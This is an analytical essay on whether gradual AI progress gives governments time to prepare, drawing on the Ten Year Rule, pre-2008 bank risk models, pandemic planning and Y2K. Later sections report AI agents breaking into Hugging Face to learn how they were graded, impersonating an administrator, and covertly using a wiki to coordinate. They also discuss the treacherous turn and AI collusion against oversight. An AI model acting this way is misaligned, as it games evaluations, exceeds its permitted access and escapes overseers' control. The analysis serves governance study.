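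In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted savings that would let him cut income tax. He persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs planned together, to make Britain's assumption of no major war renew itself instead of expiring after ten years. The new wording, in the Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates*, was that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years".

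Under the 1919 version of the assumption, a planner in 1927 had two years of assumed peace left, so a warship that took three years to build already needed a decision. Under the 1928 version, a planner had ten years left in 1928 and still had ten in 1931, so the assumption by itself would never require anyone to start preparing.

The committee agreed on safeguards. It would review the assumption every year by June, before the services drew up their budgets, and its secretary had to remind the prime minister when the review was due. Any department that thought circumstances had changed had a duty to ask for an earlier review. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, still objected. He told the committee that nobody could ever rule out war for the next ten years, and that it would be very dangerous to be nine and a half years away from readiness.

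The 1931 review took place on time but left the rule unchanged. According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's defence, the head of the army warned the committee that spring that Germany, its former allies and Italy were forming a bloc that wanted to revise the peace settlement. The head of the navy reported that the fleet could no longer protect British trade in a war. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to drop the rule, but his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, fought to keep it, and the committee renewed it in June.

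A few months later Japan began military operations in Manchuria, and early in 1932 it attacked Shanghai, where Britain had large commercial interests. The British government could not act firmly without risking a war it was unprepared to fight. Within a month the chiefs of staff called for an end to the rule. The Cabinet dropped it in March, but added that this did not justify raising spending without regard to the country's finances.

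Dropping the rule achieved little by itself. Its main early effect on Britain's home defences was that they lost an air squadron to Singapore. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, from the official history of war production, describes the slow progress that followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1932 | Cabinet drops the rule |
| November 1933 | A committee starts work on the "worst deficiencies" |
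| July 1934 | Government adopts a first scheme of air expansion, but cuts the committee's overall spending plan by about a third |
| February 1936 | Cabinet approves the first air scheme with modern aircraft and large reserves |
| March 1938 | Arms orders begin to gain some priority over civilian business |
| Spring 1939 | Government begins to plan for a land war in Europe |
| September 1939 | War |

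Annual British spending on weapons and stores rose from £37 million in the year ending March 1934 to £273 million five years later, but the factories could not keep up. The 1936 air scheme called for more than 8,000 new aircraft in three years. After two years the air force had received 4,500, about 3,000 of them from earlier orders.

Years of small orders had shrunk the arms industry. *Introductory*, the first chapter of the same history, reports that the Royal Arsenal at Woolwich employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. At least four major private armament firms existed in 1913, and only one was left by 1934. The aircraft maker Westland made steel beer barrels to try to stay in business. A government can restore a budget quickly, but training toolmakers and designers takes years. In 1937 the army was still using wooden dummies in place of its heavier tanks on manoeuvres.

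It is much less clear how far the rule was to blame. Britain had seven and a half years between dropping it and going to war, and other things also slowed rearmament. The Treasury feared wrecking the recovery from the Depression, and until 1938 the Cabinet insisted that arms production must not interfere with normal trade. Disarmament talks caused further delay. In February 1934 the air minister told colleagues that he was "gravely perturbed" by how far other countries were ahead, but thought it inadvisable to propose a larger programme while the talks were undecided, according to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935). Some of the delay was useful, because the Spitfire and its contemporaries were still in development and the air staff did not want squadrons full of aircraft that would soon be obsolete.

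Historians have also questioned how much the rule mattered while it was in force. John Ferris found in the 1980s that it had little effect on the armed services before 1924. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, accepts that the Treasury later used it to tighten control over defence spending, but argues that even in the 1920s its impact was more modest than most historians had thought. Bell also argues that Churchill can't be blamed for the rule's effects after he left office in 1929. Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* (2006) goes further and denies that Britain disarmed at all. After adjusting for price changes, defence spending stayed about the same from 1924 to 1934. In 1935 the navy had six aircraft carriers while Japan and the United States had four each, and in 1940 Britain built about 50% more aircraft than Germany.

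The weapons spending figures in *Introductory* support part of this revision. The three services counted differently, so any total is rough, but together they spent about £25.7 million in the year to March 1928, £24.5 million two years later and £21.1 million the year after that. If the self-renewing rule of July 1928 had been the main cause, the drop should have come sooner. It came only after the Depression had begun and Britain had signed a 1930 naval treaty limiting its cruisers, and most of it was in navy spending. The army was weak throughout, spending about £2 million a year on weapons.

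The forecast behind Britain's Ten Year Rule, that there would be no major war for ten years, was more accurate than its reputation suggests. War came in September 1939, so the forecast was true on every date from August 1919 until September 1929, and false only for the rule's last two and a half years. Ministers made a worse mistake in assuming they would see a war coming early enough to rebuild their forces, and they very nearly didn't. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern aircraft. A year later, 26 of 39 did. I don't think the rule caused all of this.

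 The rule most plausibly prolonged a neglect that began with debt, by giving the Treasury a ready answer to every request.

### Bank supervision before 2008

Banking regulation assumed continued calm implicitly, through the data it let banks use. From the mid-1980s, output and inflation in rich countries fluctuated less than before, and economists named the period the Great Moderation. In 1996 the Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Those models could use as little as one year of price data.

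The standard measure was value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. Suppose a trading desk may hold any position as long as it would lose no more than £10 million on 99 days out of 100. If daily price changes follow a bell curve and σ is their standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility, then:

largest allowed position = £10 million ÷ (2.33 × σ)

When σ is 1%, the desk may hold £429 million. If σ falls to 0.5% after some quiet years, the same rule lets it hold £858 million. If σ then jumps to 2%, the 1-in-100 loss on that larger position is £40 million, four times the £10 million the limit was meant to allow. Without the quiet years the loss would have been £20 million, because traders following the rule would have held half as much.

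Some economists dissented. Those at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, warned for years that risk builds up in good times. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation might have made a catastrophic meltdown more likely. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided.

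Markets for mortgage-backed debt seized up in August 2007. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. On a bell curve, a move that large should not happen once in the life of the universe, so the model was plainly wrong. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, suffered a run that September, less than three months after its regulator had approved its use of internal models under new capital rules. Lehman Brothers failed a year later. In July 2009 the Basel Committee told banks to add a loss estimate based on a year of severe stress by the end of 2011. Broader reforms, including buffers that banks build up in good times, followed in 2010 and took most of a decade to phase in.

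As with the Ten Year Rule, the crisis had other causes, including bonuses that rewarded short-term profit and political support for light regulation. We can't separate their effects by studying one crisis, so Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, looked at 259 banking crises in 60 countries, using stock-market data that begin in 1800 for Britain and the United States and run to 2010.

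They calculated the volatility of monthly inflation-adjusted share returns for each country and year. They then estimated a slow-moving trend from past data only, so that each year's volatility counted as high or low by the standards of the time. Finally, they tested whether the average deviation from this trend over the previous five years predicted the start of a banking crisis, controlling for income, inflation, public debt, political institutions, recent crises, and differences between regions and decades.

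The level of volatility predicted nothing once they included these controls. Volatility below trend did. Each 1% by which it averaged below trend over five years went with a 1.01% rise in the probability of a crisis. Both figures are best read as percentage points. A typical rich country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, or 2.7% a year, so one extra point is a large increase. The effect depended on how long the calm lasted:

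| Period over which volatility is averaged | Rise in crisis probability for each 1% below trend |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.64% |
| 2 years | 0.68% |
| 5 years | 1.01% |
| 10 years | 0.84% |

Danielsson and colleagues suggest that expectations take a few years of calm to shift, and that after a long calm, people come to see low volatility as normal and it stops encouraging them to take extra risk. Their method may contribute to this weakening effect, because a trend estimated from past data drifts down during a long calm. Either way, the effect depends on how calm markets are relative to expectations. Average share volatility across countries was higher in 1985–2006 than in the earlier periods they compared.

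The study also found evidence that calm might do damage by encouraging banks to lend more and take more risk. In 37 countries with credit data from the 1960s onwards, volatility 1% below trend was followed by 0.73% more excess lending. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, it was followed by a 0.63% rise in excess leverage, meaning that banks held more assets for each unit of their own capital. Leverage rose even after allowing for the growth of lending, which is consistent with banks using data from calm periods to justify riskier positions.

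Low volatility was a useful but noisy warning signal. When the model compared a year in which a crisis began with one in which none did, it rated the crisis year as riskier 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also had some predictive power when fitted only to earlier years. A signal of that quality might catch 70% of crises while raising false alarms in 30% of other years. In 1,000 country-years with 27 crises, it would then flag 19 of the crises and 292 years in which no crisis began, so about 94% of its warnings would be false.

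The link does not appear before 1914, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships, or in a smaller sample of 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006. Volatility above trend also predicted crises after 1945, though not in the Great Moderation. The study measures what banks did, not how ready their supervisors were. It is still the best evidence in any of these cases because it counts calm periods that ended well. It also adds to the worry about AI, because calm in banking seems to make the crisis itself more likely by leading people to take on more risk. A hospital or power company that hands more work to AI after each trouble-free year would be increasing its exposure in a similar way.

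### Planning for the wrong pandemic

British pandemic planners considered the possibility of disaster, but they expected it to be of a familiar type. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while SARS, a coronavirus that killed almost 800 people worldwide in 2003, produced four probable cases in Britain and no deaths.

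The official estimates reflected that history. In the 2017 edition of the register, the possible death toll was up to 750,000 for pandemic influenza but up to 100 for a newly emerging infectious disease. In its 2011 pandemic strategy, the government said that it would be impossible to stop a new influenza virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources. Britain therefore stockpiled antiviral drugs and had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale.

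Part of the problem was that few insiders objected. A 2016 exercise based on MERS, another coronavirus, did prompt questions about quarantine and protective equipment. A larger exercise that October showed that Britain could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe influenza pandemic, even though this was the shock planners had chosen to prepare for. Yet in October 2019 an outside assessment, the Global Health Security Index, ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness, behind the United States.

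Britain confirmed its first COVID-19 cases at the end of January 2020. On 12 March the government stopped testing and tracing in the community because it lacked the capacity. On 23 March it imposed a lockdown, which its 2011 pandemic strategy had not considered. England's national test-and-trace service opened on 28 May, four months after the first cases.

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found that the government had a single, outdated strategy and virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. It also found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific advice and had not challenged it enough, and that advisers had been prone to groupthink. The inquiry criticised the failure to act on lessons from earlier exercises. Some of the work to apply those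 lessons had stopped because officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

The failure probably had more to do with the decision not to prepare to stop the virus than with overlooking transmission by people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues blame the latter, but that explanation is too simple, since influenza can also spread before symptoms appear. The decision was defensible for influenza, which spreads faster from person to person and for which the country had stockpiled drugs, but it left officials with very little to use against anything else.

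New Zealand shows that a country with the wrong plan can still respond well. Its pandemic plan was also written for influenza, but in March 2020 the government switched to eliminating the virus, closed the border and recorded about 25 deaths that year. New Zealand's isolation and few early cases gave it advantages that Britain lacked. Even so, the comparison suggests that how quickly leaders discard a plan can matter as much as its contents.

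### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Nobody had lived through such a disaster, yet governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on checking and repairs. In 1998 President Clinton put one official, John Koskinen, in charge of the American effort, and Congress passed a law to protect firms that shared information about their fixes. January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures.

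The year 2000 computer problem was unusually easy to prepare for. Everyone knew the deadline, engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward, and managers knew that customers could sue them if it failed. Small failures also appeared early, such as card readers that rejected credit cards expiring in 2000. Programmers had warned about two-digit years since the 1970s, but most organisations still began serious work only in the second half of the 1990s.

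People still disagree about whether the money spent preparing for Y2K was well spent. Sceptics point out that countries which did much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble. But those countries often relied less on old custom-built systems, and they benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for everyone. Some of the missed faults were serious. In Sheffield, a date error gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Y2K is good evidence that institutions can prepare for something unprecedented, but weaker evidence that this much preparation was necessary.

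### After SARS

Several East Asian governments responded to COVID-19 through institutions they had built after earlier outbreaks. SARS infected more than 300 people in Taiwan in 2003 and exposed poor coordination between hospitals and officials. The following year, Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, when Taiwanese officials learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, they began checking passengers on flights from the city. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

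South Korea had only three SARS cases, but a MERS outbreak in 2015 infected 186 people and killed 38. A shortage of tests made the outbreak worse, and legislators then allowed the regulator to authorise unapproved test kits in an emergency. The regulator authorised the first COVID-19 kit on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than twenty known cases. Britain knew about the SARS and MERS outbreaks but had not suffered much from either.

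Experience did not help everyone, and its benefits did not always last. SARS killed more than 40 people in and around Toronto, and Ontario afterwards bought some 55 million protective masks, but it let most of them expire before 2020. This resembles the decline in flood insurance that Gallagher measured. Hong Kong, which lost 299 people to SARS, kept COVID-19 deaths very low for two years. That success created a new period of calm, in which many older residents saw little reason to be vaccinated. When the Omicron variant broke through in early 2022, the city for a time had one of the highest death rates in the world.

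A recent shock also leads planners to focus on similar threats. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials drew from them. The scenarios date from the years after the attacks of September 2001. Governments that had suffered from SARS were lucky that the next pandemic was also caused by a coronavirus.

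### How far the cases can be trusted

The Ten Year Rule, the 2008 crisis and Britain's influenza plan are famous because they ended badly. In the banking example, someone who looked only at the 19 crises would miss the 292 flagged years in which no crisis followed, and would conclude that calm leads to disaster. Institutions that planned on calm and were right are also easy to miss. If ministers had dropped the Ten Year Rule in 1929, people would remember it as a decade of sensible thrift or, more likely, not remember it at all.

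Dissenters also look better in hindsight than they should, because people who warned of wars and crashes that never came have mostly been forgotten. Even the famous dissenters were often wrong in detail. In November 1934 Churchill told Parliament that Germany's air force was approaching equality with Britain's. Germany then had several hundred suitable military aircraft, many without engines or other essential parts, while Britain had 880 in its front line. Churchill was right that Germany was catching up, but he put the date too early. Six years before that speech, he had himself made the Ten Year Rule renew automatically.

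These cases show that planning for continuity can leave an institution unprepared, but not how often it does. In each case, the institution also had reasons not to prepare that would have existed without the calm: debt and tax cuts in the 1920s, profit in banking, and other demands on officials' time before COVID-19. Calm made it easier to act on those reasons because nobody could point to a recent disaster. Only the volatility study comes close to measuring the separate effect of calm, and it covers only banks.

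There are too few successes to show what reliably works, and some of their apparent causes were also present in the failures. Putting someone in charge helped with the year 2000 problem, but Britain also had an official responsible for calling for a review of the Ten Year Rule and a health department in charge of pandemic planning. A recent shock helped Taiwan, but British ministers adopted the Ten Year Rule nine months after the end of the First World War, which had left them short of money and the public tired of arms. A shock seems to help when it reveals a specific gap, such as missing test kits, and somebody closes that gap through law or a permanent staff before interest fades.

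None of the failed plans had a fixed date on which the assumption of calm expired. Nobody can predict when AI will jump, but officials can set a date for an assumption to expire, as ministers did in 1919. Anyone who wanted to keep counting on peace after 1929 would then have had to argue for it. That changed in 1928, when the assumption began to continue by default and anyone who wanted to end it had to make the case.

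## Does gradual progress give governance time to prepare?

Supporters of gradual AI progress hope that weak systems will cause small problems before strong ones can cause large problems, so that governments can find out what they lack while mistakes still do little harm. South Korea, for example, could authorise COVID-19 tests quickly because its legislators had learned from an earlier, smaller outbreak what was missing. Supporters can accept that calm makes institutions careless, but they think that meeting powerful AI with no experience of weaker versions would be much worse.

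### Weaker systems come first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to make than the machine itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still bring almost as much economic growth and military power. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the dispute is mainly about what the world will be like before the most powerful systems arrive. He says people who expect a fast takeoff picture a world that still looks much like 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage.

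According to Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the danger in a slow takeoff becomes obvious before it becomes extreme. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to get involved. A fast takeoff would begin while the conventional view was still that transformative AI was thirty years away, and safety methods would have to work the first time. But nobody would control a slow takeoff, because many firms and states would shape the outcome by competing. People who expect one should therefore work on their ability to influence governments and companies. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely, but still gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

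A simple formula shows what the argument needs:

lead time = (dangerous level − level at which people take notice) ÷ progress per year

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 100 points on some index, people take notice at 60, and progress runs at 10 points a year. Governments then have four years to prepare. If they need three to pass a law and hire staff, they finish with a year to spare. Christiano in effect claims that people will take notice well below the dangerous level.

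### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) adopted a similar argument as company policy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people, policymakers and institutions could see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. It wanted to avoid situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right". It added that planning without real experience was hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

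Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same case to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said that a large part of the company's strategy was to let people gain experience with AI systems while they were still weak and flawed, so that society had time to adjust. He also asked for a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. These made his proposal more complete than release alone, because someone would be responsible for acting on what people learned from the releases.

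OpenAI said it might change its plan if releases began to do more harm than good, and that it expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the start was slow. By 2025, it was saying that it expected progress to be continuous. If the last stages are fast, the chance to learn while the stakes are low will end just before those lessons are most needed. OpenAI also earns money from releases, which doesn't make its argument wrong but is a good reason for outsiders to judge when releases have begun to do more harm than good.

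Altman went further and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. The full argument for this has four steps:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one. Governments have time to respond, capabilities don't leap past existing safeguards, and developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.
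2. Such a takeoff is more likely if it starts soon. Only a few companies, mostly Western, can build the most advanced systems, so they could agree to slow down more easily than a larger group could later. There is also less unused computing power for a new method to exploit, which was Leicht's concern about plateaus.
3. A year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it. Researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and legislators tend to respond to things that already exist.
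4. The remaining dangers are manageable. Leading developers can pause once tests show that a system is dangerous, and AI assistants can do much of the safety research.

One implication is that withholding a system can be riskier than releasing it. If a rival releases something similar later, the public faces a larger jump in capability with less practice at adapting.

Even on this view, a late start would be better if the takeoff lasted just as long either way, because the world would have more years to prepare beforehand. So the argument depends on how much a delay shortens the takeoff. Suppose an early start gives five years before a takeoff that lasts six, while a late start gives ten years before one that lasts three. If a year during the takeoff is worth *w* years before it, the early start is better when 5 + 6*w* is more than 10 + 3*w*, or when *w* is above about 1.7. That seems easy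 to satisfy. But nobody has measured how delay affects the length of a takeoff, and companies may have little control over it. If the technology largely determines the speed, hurrying gives up five years of preparation without making the takeoff much longer.

The claim that a few Western firms could easily coordinate is also less plausible now. According to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the best models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A pause by the leading firms would therefore gain little time unless the developers close behind them also paused.

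### Why a jump in the laboratory might not reach society at once

Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think governance will have time to prepare even if progress in the laboratory isn't smooth. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Methods may improve suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, because each later stage has its own speed limits. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

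Some of their best evidence comes from areas where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, shows why people are cautious about complex models. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

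Adoption can be slow even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. The 2024 figures describe much weaker AI than today's, so electricity may be the more useful example, although software needs no new buildings.

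If effects arrive this slowly, governments can adapt as they go. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include incident reporting, early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, which would all be useful however AI develops. They mostly oppose nonproliferation, meaning measures to limit the number of actors with powerful AI. A single stolen model or cheaper training method could defeat such measures.

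Narayanan explained the reasoning in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. If weak models spread widely, society can develop an "immune system" whose defences grow along with the threat. If the first model to spread is a very strong one, nobody has practised defending against weaker ones. This extends the worry about smooth progress, because a policy can also create a quiet period that leaves society unprepared. A successful ban on sharing powerful models might bring years with little misuse, followed by a jump in what attackers could do when the ban failed.

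Slow adoption gives much less protection against deliberate harm. A hospital has to retrain its staff before AI changes how it works, but a criminal can use a new hacking tool the day it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, so for protection against misuse they rely on defenders getting at least as much help from AI as attackers do, and on governments investing in resilience. Cotra made the related point that the timing of AI's first serious damage depends on its least cautious users, even though AI won't have changed everything until the most cautious, such as hospitals and law firms, have adopted it.

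### How the argument fared in 2026

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) count this and similar incidents as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The public learned of the misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. The public reaction was fierce, although the damage was fairly small. This is roughly what Christiano's argument predicts.

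But outsiders mostly hear about agents that hide their actions badly. They would see a record of clumsy incidents whether or not more skilful agents had gone undetected, so that record is only modest evidence that dangerous behaviour will always appear in a mild form first.

Kapoor and Narayanan also listed their mistakes. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. The last mistake matters most for governance, because slow adoption does not delay harm that begins during testing, before any customer has the product.

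Gradual progress did help people learn about AI's effect on hacking. In 2025, Narayanan told Cotra that evidence of cybersecurity tilting towards attackers as AI improved would convince him that some level of capability was too dangerous to reach without new safeguards. He saw no such evidence then. By September 2026, he and Kapoor thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they called for urgent action. Narayanan had named a test in advance and then took the new evidence seriously, which is how learning should work on the optimistic view. This example doesn't show whether governments moved as quickly.

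The two also say that their confidence is conditional. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, perhaps because AI had begun to improve itself. An official who relies on the framework therefore needs a way to notice such a discontinuity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will try to provide one by measuring progress towards self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. This result is reassuring about fully automated research but less so about acceleration, since AI can speed up human researchers without replacing them, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests.

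### Could the signs stay small until late?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, doubts that people will take notice in time. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal reports progress on a benchmark in the year the AI's IQ rises from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it rises from 66 to 200. The growth rate is constant, but little more than two years separate the journal report from the change in society. On the earlier index, this is like people taking notice at 90 points instead of 60, which cuts the lead time from four years to one.

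Yudkowsky gives two reasons why AI's growing abilities might go unnoticed. First, governments can delay useful products for years, so AI may have little visible effect on the economy, but a system doesn't need government approval to cause great harm. He has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before self-driving cars are on general sale. Second, an AI with hostile aims might hide how capable it is, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

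Given the point about permits, slow adoption also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument. It delays harms that depend on widespread use, but it also delays the visible effects that would warn people about all other harms.

Yudkowsky thinks that ability may also jump. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products whose sales leap when it finally sets up a sales department. AI companies are already looking for every easy way to make their systems more useful, so on Christiano's view they should miss few such gains.

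Events so far support each side on a different point. Earlier in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could cite average economic growth and unemployment below 5% as signs that AI's effects on jobs were still modest. As Yudkowsky would have predicted, the economic data had shown little cause for alarm. But the agent incidents drew public attention anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan observed that, by September, warnings about existential risk were increasingly reaching the general public, along with calls to slow development.

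In Cotra's version of the concern, companies might use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, so that outsiders would see few effects until they encountered the result. This would require neither deception nor a leap in ability. She suggested checking whether staff inside the companies are starting to defer to AI on broad matters, such as leading teams or spending large sums. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence and supported making companies more transparent. He thinks progress will be continuous by default, but also that continuity is partly a choice. He said that if no early warning comes, the most likely reason is that people did too little of the right kind of measurement.

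### What has to start early

A warning helps only if governments can act on it before the danger arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. If the last century had run ten times faster, they note, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Human thought and parliamentary timetables would not speed up with technology. At that pace, if it took four years to pass a law and hire the staff to enforce it, the law would take effect after forty years' worth of technological change.

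Their forecast rests on a large difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of AI work that each unit of it can do has been growing about tenfold, so the total has been growing about 25-fold. At that rate, AI would contribute a twenty-fifth as much research effort as humans one year before it matched them, and 25 times as much one year after. Although this growth is smooth, someone who watched only AI's share of research would see almost nothing until the last year or two before AI matched humans. Research progress would rise more slowly than effort because many experiments take a fixed amount of time.

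MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some preparations are feasible only if people begin them before the acceleration. Their examples include agreements to share power after AGI arrives and reforms to slow-moving institutions. Governments could also remove rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI when they need it. AI advisers might improve decisions during the acceleration, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on it.

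This argument is strong for tasks that are slow for human reasons, such as negotiating a treaty, but weaker for detailed rules about technology that doesn't exist yet. Narayanan points out that people in the 1760s could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers, so a detailed electrical safety code from that decade would have been worthless.

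Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two Oxford researchers, had earlier asked how to divide effort between slow and fast takeoffs. They prefer a slow takeoff because safety researchers would know what kind of system they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also lead to hundreds of times more work than before. They therefore advise pushing for a slow takeoff whenever there is a chance to influence the speed, but they would aim present research at a fast one, where they think it would make the most difference.

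A hypothetical example makes this advice less paradoxical. Suppose only ten researchers will have contributed if takeoff is fast, but a thousand will have if it is slow. An extra researcher today adds 10% to the total in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Even if a fast takeoff has only a 20% chance, the expected addition is 2% for work aimed at the fast case and 0.08% for work aimed at the slow one, a 25-fold difference. This reasoning would fail if nothing anyone did could improve the outcome of a fast takeoff.

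Cotton-Barratt and Ord were writing about technical research, but their reasoning applies fairly well to government. A ministry that expects gradual progress should still start early on measures that must already exist when a sudden change begins, such as emergency powers. It will have time to write the other rules if progress stays gradual.

### When learning outweighs reassurance

Gradual progress provides experience with real systems, evidence of how they fail, time to build institutions and some public attention. An incident improves preparedness only if people find out about it, someone has the job and the power to respond, and the response still works on stronger systems. If each of these conditions holds half the time, independently of the others, one incident in eight leads to a lasting improvement, so twenty incidents produce two or three. If each holds 80% of the time, twenty incidents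 produce about ten.

When a company doesn't disclose an incident, outsiders can't learn from it, and they may feel reassured because the public record shows fewer incidents than occurred.

Releasing AI systems in steps does make some failures visible. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected anyone to have. Users exposed the fault with little harm done. Failures inside companies are harder to see. Agents from OpenAI took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They also imitated an administrator's account by replacing one letter of the name with a near-identical Cyrillic one. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. Narayanan and Kapoor add that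 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, draws on news reports, so it contains only cases that journalists find and choose to cover.

People have acted on what they learned from past incidents. In November 1988 a worm written by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, infected some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet. The computing community responded by creating a dedicated emergency response team (Azhar 2026, *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*). After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it. The driverless-taxi company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the lost licence was a large part of the reason. In the finance and transport cases, regulators already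 had the power to stop the activity when the incident happened.

*Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) argues that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. Governments have also been slow to use the time they had. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a policymaking process that gives people too many chances to block a decision. This hinders resilience most, because resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. Competition could also weaken existing safeguards. Asked in the Capitalisn't podcast episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan* whether a race with China might override the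 traditional brakes on new technology, Narayanan said this was "absolutely something to worry about".

The evidence is thinnest on whether lessons from weak systems hold for strong ones. Kapoor and Narayanan offer an encouraging example from cybersecurity. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders, who have better access to their own systems, learned to use them well. But in the early years of internet attacks, fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. The automated tools also had no aims of their own. Cotra warns that powerful AI systems with bad aims might cooperate against human control, in which case using some systems to check others could stop working when it mattered most.

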